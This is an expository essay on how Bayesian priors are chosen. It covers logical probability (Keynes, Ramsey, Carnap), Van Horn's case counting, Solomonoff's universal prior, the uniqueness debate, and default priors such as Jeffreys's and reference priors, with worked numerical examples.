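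Williamson does not assume, as most Bayesians do, that people should update by conditionalization, which can conflict with maximum entropy. He also denies the claim, common among objective Bayesians, that evidence always determines a single rational set of beliefs. The Mathematical Association of America's review of his 2010 book quotes him as saying that, even where probabilities are fully determined, "they are determined by more than evidence alone." On his view, two people with the same information may reasonably hold different priors, which Jaynes's demand was meant to rule out, but they have much less room to differ than de Finetti would have allowed.

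## Logical probability and the claim that evidence supports only one opinion

Jaynes's methods fix a prior only for testable information, and Williamson allows some freedom even there. An older school hoped that logic could fix priors more generally. "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man" entails "Socrates is mortal" no matter who considers it. If weaker evidence also supports a conclusion to a definite degree, regardless of the person, then a prior is correct when it equals the support that a person's earlier knowledge gives to the hypothesis.

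### Keynes's relation and Ramsey's reply

Keynes's logical relation is support of this kind. He thought that people can perceive at least some of these relations directly, and that some people have more of this logical intuition than others.

Ramsey did not perceive any logical relations of probability between propositions, and he suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about particular cases. He found it strange that everyone should know the general laws of probability but so few instances of them, as if everyone knew geometry but no one could tell whether an object was round or square. People do agree that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but none of them can say exactly what evidence that probability is relative to. The relation should be easiest to see in the simplest cases, such as the support that "This is red" gives to "That is blue",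 yet nobody claims to know the probability there.

Keynes could have blamed Ramsey's intuition, but he did not. Gillies remarks in *The subjective theory* that this would have been hard to say of so gifted a logician. He adds that even great logicians have had mistaken intuitions about ordinary deduction. Gottlob Frege, for example, accepted an axiom about sets that leads to a contradiction in a few lines.

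Frege's case also suggests why Keynes's position is weaker. Logicians found the error in Frege's axiom because it led to a contradiction, and they then repaired the axiom. If Anna has misperceived how strongly eight heads in ten tosses supports a ninth, her error need not lead to a contradiction, because her 0.75 and Clara's 0.53 are both coherent. Ramsey did not prove that Keynes's logical relation doesn't exist, but if people can't perceive it or check their perceptions, it can't settle whether Anna or Clara has the right prior.

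### Carnap's rules

Carnap tried to replace intuition with calculation. He set up a simple formal language, with names for things and words for their properties, and listed every complete description of the things in it. For three balls drawn from a bag, each white or black, there are eight such descriptions. A measure m gives each description a probability, and the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h is

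c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

This is the usual definition of conditional probability, so the whole problem is to choose m.

The obvious measure gives all eight descriptions the same probability, 1/8. After two white balls, the probability of a third is then (1/8) / (1/4), or 1/2, the same as before the first draw. Like Paul, anyone who used this measure would learn nothing from experience, so Carnap rejected it. He preferred a measure that first gives equal probability to each possible number of white balls (none, one, two or three) and then divides each number's probability equally among the orders in which that number can occur. White-white-white gets 1/4 and white-white-black gets 1/12, so after two white balls the probability of a third is (1/4) / (1/3), or 3/4. This is Anna's rule. Carnap argued that it avoided the faults of the alternatives, but he did not claim that it was the only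 adequate choice.

He later put forward the whole family of rules that λ indexes. With nᵢ things of type i among the n seen so far, and k types, the formula is

(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ)

Suppose that a person has drawn ten marbles from a bag, putting each back, and that marbles can be red, blue or green.

| Colour | Drawn | Probability next time if λ = 3 | Probability next time if λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
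| Red | 6 | 0.538 | 0.400 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Green | 1 | 0.154 | 0.275 |

With λ = 3 her probabilities nearly match the observed frequencies, and with λ = 30 they are still close to one third for each colour.

One might hope to find the best λ by asking which value gives the most accurate estimates. For fixed proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the value that makes the average squared error smallest is

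λ = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)²

and it does not depend on how many marbles she draws. For a bag that is 60% red, 30% blue and 10% green, the best λ is about 4.3. For one that is 40% red and 30% each of the others, it is 99. She would therefore have to know the proportions, which are what she is trying to learn. Short of that, her λ expresses an opinion about how uneven the colours are likely to be. She could spread her probability over several values of λ, but then she would need a prior for λ.

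The list of types also matters. If she had sorted the marbles only into red and not red, then with λ = 3 her probability for red would be 0.577 instead of 0.538, from the same draws. Carnap left the choice of λ to the person who uses the language, which brought back the personal element that Keynes had wanted to keep out.

### Counting the ways a premise can be true

Jaynes thought that Carnap had asked the wrong question. In his view, there is no general rule of induction, because different rules suit different prior information, and Carnap had left that information out. Van Horn builds on this idea in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, the source of the theorem that gave one half for the eleventh toss. His plausibility function takes only a question and a premise, and the premise must contain everything the person knows. He makes four requirements:

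1. Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
2. Defining a new term changes no plausibility that does not mention it.
3. Adding a premise that shares no terms with the question or the existing premise changes nothing.
4. If the premise makes A imply B, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Each requirement matches a property of ordinary logic. The proof gives a new name to every way of making the premise true, which the second requirement permits. Any question then takes the form "Is it one of these m cases out of n?" The third requirement implies that only the ratio m/n matters, because an unrelated premise can multiply both numbers by the same factor. The fourth ensures that different ratios give different plausibilities. The probability of A is therefore the share of cases in which A is true.

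Suppose a person knows only that Peter or Maria is at home. There are three cases: Peter alone, Maria alone, or both. Peter is at home in two of them, so the probability that he is at home is 2/3.

This number does stay the same under some changes of vocabulary. If someone replaces "Maria is at home" with "exactly one of them is at home", she can still describe the same three situations, and the probability that Peter is at home is still 2/3. Van Horn proves that the answer stays the same under any translation that matches the cases one to one.

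This probability depends on how finely the cases are described. Suppose the house has two floors, so that if Maria is at home she is either upstairs or downstairs. There are now five cases. Peter is alone in one, he is with Maria in two, and Maria is alone in two. The probability that Peter is at home falls to 3/5. If the premise lists ten rooms that Maria could be in, it falls to 11/21, or 0.52, even though the number of rooms is irrelevant to whether Peter is at home.

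Van Horn could answer that the premise has changed, so the probability may change too. The third requirement does not rule out this change, because the sentence about rooms mentions Maria and so is not unrelated. A person could get back to 2/3 by also listing ten places where Maria might be if she is out. But they would do so only because they already think the number of rooms has no bearing on whether Maria is at home, which is a judgement about probability.

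In some problems the finer description is clearly right. Three boxes each have two drawers, with one coin in each drawer. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a coin of each kind, but you don't know which is which. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. If you consider only that box, there are two cases, and the other coin is gold in one of them, which gives a probability of 1/2. If you list every arrangement of all three boxes, six cases fit what you saw and the other coin is gold in four, which gives the correct answer of 2/3. The theorem gives one answer for each premise, but a person must still decide which premise describes her situation.

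She can also choose a premise that leads to almost any prior she likes. To reproduce Anna's, Van Horn supposes that the bias is 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%, and that each toss has one of a hundred hidden states. If the bias is 30%, the coin lands heads in 30 of those states. Every bias then fits the same number of cases, so each has a probability of 1/101, and each toss is now evidence about the others. Clara could get her own prior by dividing the biases near one half into more cases than the rest. Van Horn thinks unequal probabilities generally arise this way. But neither woman knows anything about hidden states, so each would be writing her opinion into the premise. He also leaves open whether everything a person knows can be put into such statements.

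### A prior that favours short programs

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different objection, that Carnap's rules count outcomes and ignore their order. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on forever, Anna's probability of heads is exactly 1/2 before each head and above 1/2 before each tail, so she never gives more than 1/2 to what happens next. The same is true of Clara, and of anyone who uses Carnap's formula with two outcomes and a positive λ.

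Putnam showed that every usable method has a weakness of this kind. If a computer can work out a method's predictions, it can also generate a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the method has given a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence follows a definite rule, but the method never learns to predict it. So no method that a computer could carry out can learn every pattern that a computer could generate.

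Ray Solomonoff, an American computer scientist, proposed a prior in 1964 that learns all such patterns. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains it in the rigorous form that the mathematician Leonid Levin later gave it. Take a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer if it receives suitable instructions, and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit (bit). The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

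M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that merely add digits to another on the list. A particular program of 10 bits has a probability of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. A million heads in a row is therefore far more probable than a typical jumble of a million heads and tails, because a short program can print the heads, while the jumble needs a program about as long as itself. To predict the next outcome, one divides M of the sequence with that outcome added by M of the sequence so far.

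The same prior is also a weighted average of all the rival ways of predicting that fit Levin's framework, and this gives it a remarkable guarantee. Suppose that a forecaster who gave a probability q to what actually happened loses −log₂ q points, so that a probability of 1/2 costs her one point and 1/4 costs two. If some rival has weight w in the average, then

M(x) ≥ w × (the rival's probability for x)

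because the other terms cannot be negative. Taking logarithms, the average never falls more than −log₂ w points behind that rival, on any sequence of any length. A rival with a weight of one in a thousand can gain a lead of at most ten points, even over a million tosses. Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concludes that Solomonoff's prior solves the problem that subjectivists had left open, of how to choose the starting probabilities.

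### The choice of machine

The prior depends on which universal computer runs the programs. If machine U can simulate machine V after reading an instruction c bits long, then U's probability for any sequence is at least 2⁻ᶜ times V's. If c is 100, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. Defenders have still considered the choice of machine unimportant, because c does not grow with the length of the sequence.

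It is easy to build a universal machine that gives an absurd answer. Take an ordinary universal machine and alter it to read one extra bit first. If the bit is 0, the altered machine prints the ten tosses that Anna and Clara saw, followed by tails forever. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. It can still imitate every computer, using programs one bit longer, so it is universal too. If the ordinary machine gave those ten tosses a probability of 0.001, the altered machine gives tails on the eleventh a probability of at least 0.999.

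Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that a suitable machine will predict any continuation of a short sequence, and that it is hard to define a "natural" machine that would exclude such tricks. They reply that the effect fades as the sequence grows, and that a person can lengthen the sequence by putting what she already knows before the data, even the whole of scientific knowledge. This would defeat the altered machine above, whose trick works only if the sequence begins with those ten tosses. It is also good advice for any Bayesian, but it makes the prior harmless by giving it a great deal of data first, and someone could still design a machine around the longer sequence. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two such priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

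Putnam's argument causes a second difficulty. Someone who uses Solomonoff's prior can learn every pattern that a computer could generate, so no computer can calculate the prior's predictions. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. A prediction is a ratio of two such values, so its approximations can move up as well as down. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point, and if she stops it by a definite rule, she is using a method that a computer can carry out and that Putnam's construction defeats.

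Defenders reply that priors based on different machines usually converge as data accumulate, and that a person can use an approximation that a computer can calculate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not converge with one another. The exact priors cannot be calculated, so a person who wants to calculate must use an approximation, and then her choice of machine may never stop mattering.

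Solomonoff's prior can also be incoherent. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of the next digit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. If one of the two has to occur, de Finetti could make a Dutch book against anyone who used these probabilities to price bets. Solomonoff described a way to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, but the rescaled prior is even harder to approximate.

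Many admirers of Solomonoff's prior think it justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that it does not, and that its apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption that the data come from a process a computer could carry out. His 2026 chapter adds that the same family of priors results if the programs come from many sources other than a fair coin, in which case a shorter program need not be more probable. The prior learns so much because it gives some weight to every rival hypothesis, however one describes the weights. In his view, the advice to approximate it means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, since any method a computer can carry out approximates the prior for some choice of machine. He thinks people who build learning programs would do better to ask what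 their methods assume and when those assumptions are appropriate.

This defeats the claim that Solomonoff found the one right prior, but a person who spreads her weight widely is still guaranteed to lose only a limited amount to any rival on her list. The limit for each rival depends on the weight she gave it, and de Finetti would call that weight her opinion.

### Can the evidence permit more than one opinion?

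Some philosophers have also argued that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude to any proposition, even if nobody has a formula for finding it. This view is called the uniqueness thesis, and those who deny it are called permissivists. Much of the present debate began with a 2005 paper by Roger White, who defends uniqueness.

*Impermissive Bayesianism* (Meacham 2013) restates the thesis as a claim about priors. Given conditionalization, and setting aside some unusual cases, the thesis holds exactly when each person has only one permissible prior, the same for everyone. At the other extreme is the view that every coherent prior is permissible, which is close to de Finetti's position. Meacham calls the views in between moderate. A less obvious possibility is that each person has exactly one permissible prior but different people have different ones.

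Some intuitions count against the claim that evidence supports only one opinion, and others count in its favour. Meacham imagines an agent who has just come into existence and has no evidence, and asks how confident she should be that several thousand chickens are nearby. It is hard to believe that only one number would be rational. An example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman supports the other side. Call something "grue" if somebody observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Since both hypotheses entail the evidence, Bayes' theorem raises both by the same factor. If their priors were 0.2 and 0.001, and the evidence had a probability of 0.25, they rise to 0.8 and 0.004. The evidence doesn't favour green over grue, so the preference must come from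 the prior. Most people think that someone with the opposite preference would be irrational, not merely unusual. As Meacham says, this counts against allowing every coherent prior, but a moderate can exclude the person who prefers grue and still allow both Anna and Clara.

White argues that a juror can rationally believe that Smith is guilty only if the evidence supports his guilt, and that the same evidence can't also support his innocence. Meacham replies that evidence supports a conclusion only against a background of other beliefs. Someone who thinks a machine's red light signals normal running has evidence that the machine works when the light is on, while someone who thinks the light is an alarm has evidence that it is broken. At the start of inquiry, the background is the prior. If White means that evidence can't support both conclusions under one prior, permissivists agree. If he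 means that it can't support one conclusion under one permissible prior and the other conclusion under another, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

White's better-known argument is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits a juror to believe either that Smith is guilty or that he is innocent, it seems that she might as well toss a coin or believe whichever she likes, and no sensible juror would think it rational to form a belief in either way.

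A Bayesian permissivist has a good reply for anyone who already has a prior, because that prior and the evidence together allow only one posterior. Suppose Anna learns that Clara's 0.53 is as permissible as her own 0.75, and considers tossing another coin to choose between them. Under the quadratic rule, Anna expects Clara's number to receive a penalty about 0.05 points larger than her own, so she expects the toss to add 0.025 to her penalty. She therefore has a reason to keep her opinion, even though she grants that Clara is not irrational.

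Other permissivists make a similar argument without the arithmetic. The American philosopher Thomas Kelly starts from William James's observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably weigh these aims differently. Miriam Schoenfield holds that a person need not think her standards arbitrary if she thinks they are more likely than others to lead her to the truth. Ye (2019) describes the usual reply from defenders of uniqueness, which is that appealing to standards only moves the arbitrariness from the beliefs to the standards.

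The rejoinder has some force when applied to priors. Anna's reason to prefer 0.75 comes from her own prior, and the man who thinks the moon is made of cheese could defend his view in the same way. Her calculation cannot give her an independent reason for starting with that prior. De Finetti would have accepted this, since it doesn't show that a unique prior exists, but he would have denied that she can step outside all her opinions and regard two priors as equally good. The argument is a bigger problem for a moderate, who claims to have an impersonal list of acceptable priors and then has to say why a person should hold one of them rather than another.

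*Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) makes a more recent case for permissivism about priors, based on people's attitudes to the risk of being wrong. To illustrate with the quadratic rule, suppose that a person has no evidence about some event and judges each number she could announce by a weighted average of its best and worst possible penalties. If she gives the worst penalty a weight of at least one half, she should announce 0.5. If she gives it a weight of 0.3, her average is smallest at 0.3 or 0.7, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. So two people with the same lack of evidence may have different priors, and the bolder one has two equally good choices. Williamson's argument for caution corresponds to giving the worst penalty all the weight. Anyone who thinks that rationality requires that much caution will reject the bolder person's prior, so the argument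 for permissivism depends on the claim that people may reasonably differ about risk.

Titelbaum and Kopec suspect that much of the support for uniqueness comes from the idea that, under permissivism, anything goes and the truth hardly matters. They reply that permissivism implies neither. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* calls permissivism about degrees of belief "an extremely popular position" among epistemologists, even though the paper opposes a stronger form of permissivism about outright belief. Anna and Clara need only the popular version, because they differ in their degrees of belief.

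*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* also challenges permissivism. Permissivists have mostly relied on examples, and the paper argues that they can't explain why the evidence permits several attitudes in those cases, or how many it permits. De Finetti could answer that the evidence permits every coherent opinion, but then he has to accept the grue-lover as coherent and has no further grounds for criticism. Moderates have no such simple answer. If they allow Carnap's λ to be 2 or 100, it is unclear whether they should also allow a million, at which a person would hardly learn from ten tosses, and where the permissible values end.

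An unclear boundary does not prove that only one value is right, just as doubt about how many grains make a heap does not prove that only one number does. Defenders of uniqueness must also explain why λ should be exactly 2 and not 2.1.

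## Default priors: objectivity by convention

Most statisticians who call themselves objective Bayesians want a rule that produces a prior from a statistical model, such as tosses of a coin with a constant bias. They do not claim that logic or evidence singles out one value of λ. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They look for priors that carry little information, in some definite sense, and perform well in use, and they want the profession to agree on them. Statisticians call these default priors.

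### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys published the best-known rule in 1946. He wanted a prior that does not depend on how a person describes the unknown quantity, and a flat prior fails that test. Anna can describe her coin by its bias θ, or by ψ = (2/π) arcsin √θ, which also runs from 0 to 1. A flat prior on θ gives a probability of 1/4 that the bias is below 1/4, but a flat prior on ψ gives the same event a probability of 1/3.

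Jeffreys's rule relies on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish one value of θ from its neighbours. It is the average square of the rate at which the logarithm of the likelihood changes with θ:

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ) / dθ)²]

The prior is proportional to √I(θ). For one toss, the rate of change is 1/θ after a head and −1/(1 − θ) after a tail, so I(θ) is 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), or 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. This makes the prior proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)], which has the same effect as adding half a head and half a tail to the observed tosses. After eight heads in ten tosses, the prior leads to a probability of 8.5/11, or 0.77, for heads on the next toss, slightly above Anna's 0.75.

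The square root makes the rule independent of the description. If a person replaces θ with some other quantity φ, the rate of change is multiplied by dθ/dφ, the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)², and its square root by |dθ/dφ|. A prior density must be multiplied by this last factor to keep the same probability for the same set of coins. She therefore gets the same prior whether she applies the rule before or after converting. Under either description of the coin, the probability that the bias is below 1/4 is 1/3. For locations and scales, the rule gives, respectively, the flat prior and the 1/σ prior that Jaynes derived from changes of origin and units.

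The rule works badly when there are several unknowns. Jeffreys set it aside for a bell curve whose mean and spread are both unknown, and treated the two separately. Berger and colleagues give a worse case, which fits Carnap's bag of marbles. Suppose marbles come in 1,000 colours and a person draws two crimson ones and one green one. Jeffreys's rule adds half an imaginary marble of every colour, 500 in all, so her probability that the next marble is crimson is 2.5/503, or 0.005. In Carnap's formula, that is λ = 500. Berger and colleagues would add only a thousandth of a marble of each colour, so λ is 1 and the probability is 0.50. They know of no problem with several unknowns in which the original rule has proved satisfactory.

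### Reference priors

Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which the data can be expected to teach the most. He measured this by how far the posterior moves from the prior, averaged over the data that the prior predicts:

Σ p(x) ∫ π(θ | x) log [π(θ | x) / π(θ)] dθ

where the sum covers every possible result x. Someone who is already certain of θ scores zero, because no data will move her.

The formula gives a prior that nobody wants as a default if it is applied to a single toss. With logarithms to base 2, the expected information from one toss is 0.28 for Anna with her flat prior and 0.44 for someone with Jeffreys's prior. It reaches its maximum, 1, for someone who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks each equally likely, because the toss would settle which it is. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment endlessly and maximised the expected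 information from the repetitions in the limit. For a coin, and for most models with one unknown, the result is Jeffreys's prior.

Bernardo's method also works in cases where the Fisher information does not exist. Suppose that buses run exactly θ minutes apart and a person who arrives at a random moment waits ten minutes. Jeffreys's rule does not apply because the range of possible waits, from 0 to θ, depends on θ. With the reference prior, 1/θ, the posterior probability that θ lies between 10 and 200 minutes is 95%. Intervals calculated this way, from the wait to 20 times the wait, also contain θ 95% of the time in the long run, since they miss it only when the wait is shorter than a twentieth of θ.

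When there are several unknowns, the statistician first names the quantity she cares about and then works through the unknowns one at a time, so the prior depends on her question. For measurements that follow a bell curve, she gets one prior if she wants to estimate the mean and another if she wants the mean divided by the standard deviation. De Finetti would have said that she holds two incompatible opinions about the same measurements. Berger (2006), in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, replies that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, which has to include the goal of the analysis.

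### Berger and Goldstein

That paper was one side of a debate in the journal *Bayesian Analysis* between James Berger, an American statistician, and Michael Goldstein, a British subjectivist. Berger doubted that anyone would find a completely coherent objective method for all of science. He thought statisticians could often find the best default for a specific problem and should otherwise settle for a convention.

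Berger's main argument was practical. In 1999 a psychiatrist, Mossman, telephoned him to ask for confidence limits on the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. This probability depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often healthy people test positive. Mossman had only small samples for each. Berger told him to use Jeffreys's prior for all three proportions, draw 10,000 random sets of values from the posteriors, calculate the probability for each set, and discard the top and bottom 2.5%. Mossman had the method running on a spreadsheet within a few hours.

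The method also had good long-run coverage. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. Berger reports simulations with samples of 20. In one, half the patients are ill and the test is right for 90% of both the ill and the healthy. The default intervals missed 2.8% of the time on one side and 2.4% on the other, while a standard method based on log odds missed 0.04% and 4.4%. The best of the older methods, by Gart and Nam, did nearly as well as the default, and slightly better in one of the three cases he lists. But the default intervals were shorter on average and much easier to calculate.

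Personal priors can also be very expensive to obtain. Berger worked on a study of cars' fuel economy with about 3,000 unknowns, and his team trained engineers to state their priors. At first the engineers were far too confident, and the priors of different experts almost never overlapped. The team still had to use default priors for most of the unknowns. Berger added that government regulators prefer analyses that leave out the opinions of the scientists involved, since in a drug trial most of them work for the manufacturer.

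Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, answered with two experiments. Joan claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first, like the lady in Fisher's experiment, and she is right about nine cups out of ten. Harry says he can foresee the toss of a fair coin, and he is right about nine tosses out of ten. Goldstein was fairly convinced by Joan and not at all by Harry, but any rule that uses only the data and the model must give the same posterior for both, because these are the same in the two experiments.

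Goldstein thought a default prior answers an easier question than the one at issue, perhaps what a stranger from another planet would conclude from Harry's ten tosses alone. He accepted such priors to save effort when the data are so strong that any reasonable prior would lead to about the same conclusion, or when so little is known that our views really are like the stranger's. He objected to the label "objective" and preferred "formal Bayes", because non-statisticians will think everyone should accept the conclusions of an "objective" analysis. In *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, his reply to the discussion, Goldstein (2006) compares the label to a money-back guarantee without any refund, which statisticians offer because the phrase influences customers.

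Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, said that the example of Harry supports separating people's opinions from what the data contribute. Suppose that, if Harry is not guessing, his success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. His nine successes then multiply the odds that he is not guessing by 9.3. Someone who started at even odds would reach a probability of 0.90 that he is not guessing, and someone who started at one in a million would reach about one in 100,000. But if the range is instead one half to 1, the factor is 18.5. Berger admitted that in such cases the separation cannot be complete.

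Berger also said that he worried most about the 99% of users who will never be expert Bayesians. He argued that readers of a published analysis can seldom check how an expert arrived at a personal prior, but can quickly see whether statisticians trust a default. In the same discussion, the statistician Tony O'Hagan had called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", and Berger pointed out that O'Hagan often used vague priors himself. Berger described himself as "a complete subjective Bayesian" in his philosophy of reasoning. He and Goldstein therefore disagreed mainly about what to do when nobody has the time to reason fully, and what to call it. Goldstein has the stronger argument about the label, since Berger kept the word "objective" largely because no other name would impress people outside statistics.

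### Three tails and two plans

A prior derived from the model also depends on the plan for collecting the data. Suppose that Anna and Clara give up their own priors, adopt Jeffreys's rule, and watch somebody toss a new coin. Anna plans to record twelve tosses, while Clara plans to record tosses until the third tail, which comes on the twelfth toss. Both therefore record the same three tails and nine heads.

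Let p be the coin's probability of landing tails. Anna's result has probability 220 p³(1 − p)⁹. Clara's has probability 55 p³(1 − p)⁹, because her last toss had to be a tail. The constants cancel in Bayes' theorem, so anyone who uses the same prior for both results gets the same posterior. Many Bayesians hold that results with proportional likelihoods always carry the same evidence, a claim known as the likelihood principle.

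Jeffreys's rule breaks the principle. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, explain that the Fisher information is the information from one toss times the expected number of tosses. Anna expects 12 tosses whatever p is, but Clara expects 3/p.

| | Anna: twelve tosses | Clara: until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 12 / [p(1 − p)] | 3 / [p²(1 − p)] |
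| Prior, proportional to | 1 / √[p(1 − p)] | 1 / [p√(1 − p)] |
| Posterior, proportional to | p²·⁵(1 − p)⁸·⁵ | p²(1 − p)⁸·⁵ |
| Mean of p | 3.5/13 = 0.27 | 3/12.5 = 0.24 |

A subjectivist will say that Clara learns nothing about the coin from her plan, so the plan cannot be a reason for a different opinion of it. The rule gives no prior to a third spectator who had no plan and stopped at the twelfth toss because the telephone rang. The result is also embarrassing because Bayesians have long complained that significance tests depend on the stopping plan too. If the coin is fair, the probability of a result at least as extreme as this one is 0.073 under Anna's plan and 0.033 under Clara's, on opposite sides of the usual 5% limit.

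George Box and George Tiao noticed the two priors in 1973 and found the difference "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree," as quoted in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018). The priors differ because the rule gives more weight to values of p about which the data will be more informative. If tails are rare, Clara will have to toss the coin many times and will learn a great deal about p, so her prior gives more weight to values of p that make tails rare. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) adds that each prior produces intervals with much better long-run coverage in its own experiment than in the other, and counts this as evidence against the likelihood principle.

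Berger called such violations the price of objectivity and said that they are usually tiny. Here the gap of 0.03 is about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation, and with 30 tails in 120 tosses it would be 0.003. He is right for most practical purposes, but accepting the violations means giving up the idea that the prior describes what Clara thinks of the coin.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept that consequence. They studied researchers who look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, a practice that some Bayesians in psychology had declared harmless. It is fully harmless, they argue, only for someone whose prior represents her beliefs so well that she would bet on it. They regard default priors as tools at least as much as beliefs, and think each should come with exact instructions about the inferences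 it can be used for.

### The marginalization paradox

Many default priors are improper, and with improper priors two correct calculations can give different answers. Stone and Dawid discovered this problem, called the marginalization paradox, in 1972 and published a full analysis with Zidek the next year.

Suppose that two lamps both burn out after 100 hours. Each fails at a constant rate, and the rate of the first, η, is unknown. The second lamp either has the same rate or fails three times as fast, and a person gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. She also gives η a flat prior over all positive numbers, which is improper. If r is the second lifetime divided by the first, Bayes' theorem gives her odds in favour of equal rates of

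(1 + 3r)³ / [3(1 + r)³]

which are 8 to 3 when r = 1, a probability of 0.73. The lifetimes appear in the formula only through their ratio, so it seems that she had no need to know the hours. Now suppose that a second person hears only the ratio. Its distribution does not depend on η, so she needs no prior for η, and her odds are

(1 + 3r)² / [3(1 + r)²]

or 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57.

The second person cannot match the first by changing her prior for equal rates, because she would need prior odds of 2 to 1 when the ratio is 1 and 2.5 to 1 when it is 3. A prior cannot depend on the data, so no prior about the two lamps yields the first person's answers. Proper priors never cause this conflict. With a proper prior for η, the hours remain relevant, and the average of the first person's answers over all the hours that fit the ratio equals the second person's answer.

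In this example the prior 1/η, which Jeffreys's rule recommends, also removes the conflict. But respected default priors can produce the same paradox in other problems. Berger's example is the correlation between two quantities, where one highly recommended prior leads to it even though the prior's intervals have exactly the right long-run coverage. He concluded that the paradox might not be such a serious fault. He also thought that subjectivists face it in practice, because an expert who has three hours to state a prior for the correlation alone will almost certainly give a different answer from one who must state priors for all five unknowns in the model. The comparison is only partly fair, since the expert could correct her inconsistency, whereas the conflict over the lamps follows from the prior itself. But Berger could add that the reference prior for the correlation avoids the paradox.

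Jaynes denied that there was a paradox. He argued that the two people must have used different information, and that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of proper ones. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, points out that Jaynes's opponents agreed about limits, and that the dispute depends on which kind of limit one takes.

An example of Stone's shows the difference. Suppose a scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one gram, and the true weight θ has an improper prior proportional to e^θ. Bayes' theorem then always centres the posterior one gram above the reading. A proper prior that approximates this one is a bell curve centred on 10,000 grams with a standard deviation of 100. If the reading were 0, this prior would also centre the posterior almost exactly on 1. But someone who held it would expect a reading near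 10,000, and would then have a posterior centred almost exactly on the reading. For any fixed reading, the improper prior's posterior is the limit of posteriors from proper priors, but it is a bad guide to those posteriors at the readings that the proper priors make likely.

Jaynes took the limit separately for each possible result. Wallstrom, following Stone, instead averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability under the proper priors, and shows that the paradox then disappears. Few improper priors pass this stricter test. The usual ones for locations and scales do, which explains why they cause so little trouble. For most problems with many related unknowns, no suitable limit seems to exist.

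### Virtues in place of "objective"

Gelman and Hennig would drop the word "objective", which Berger and Goldstein argued over, and replace it with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. They would replace "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. The old words are opposites, but an analysis can have all the virtues on both lists, although consensus sometimes conflicts with the variety of perspectives. They think a statistician should justify a prior by past data, or by explaining its effect on the results and why that effect is desirable, rather than by saying that it is simply her belief. They also warn that a generally accepted rule may be wrong for a particular case.

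Gelman and Hennig's list lets us say what is good and bad about a default. Mossman's spreadsheet is transparent and follows an accepted rule. The same kind of prior for Harry is just as transparent, but it ignores what people already know about foreseeing the future, and they count the use of relevant knowledge as part of consensus. Clara can make her analysis transparent by publishing her stopping plan.

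*Inferential Models* (2026) similarly concludes that priors from formal rules often give excellent answers, but that problems begin when people present them as objective representations of scientific ignorance. Statisticians have also not agreed on a rule. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) proposes to minimise the total information, whereas Bernardo maximised the information that the data contribute. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) derives a uniform prior, Jeffreys's prior and a reference prior for the same model.

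Recent work has clarified which improper priors are justifiable. With Stone's prior for the scale, the posterior probability that the true weight exceeds the reading is 0.84 for every possible reading, yet for every possible weight the scale reads low only half the time. This conflict is called strong inconsistency. No proper prior can produce it, because averaging over all the weights must give the same probability as averaging over all the readings. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, prove that a strongly inconsistent posterior stays at least a fixed average distance from the posterior of every proper prior, so it cannot approximate any of them, however vague the prior.

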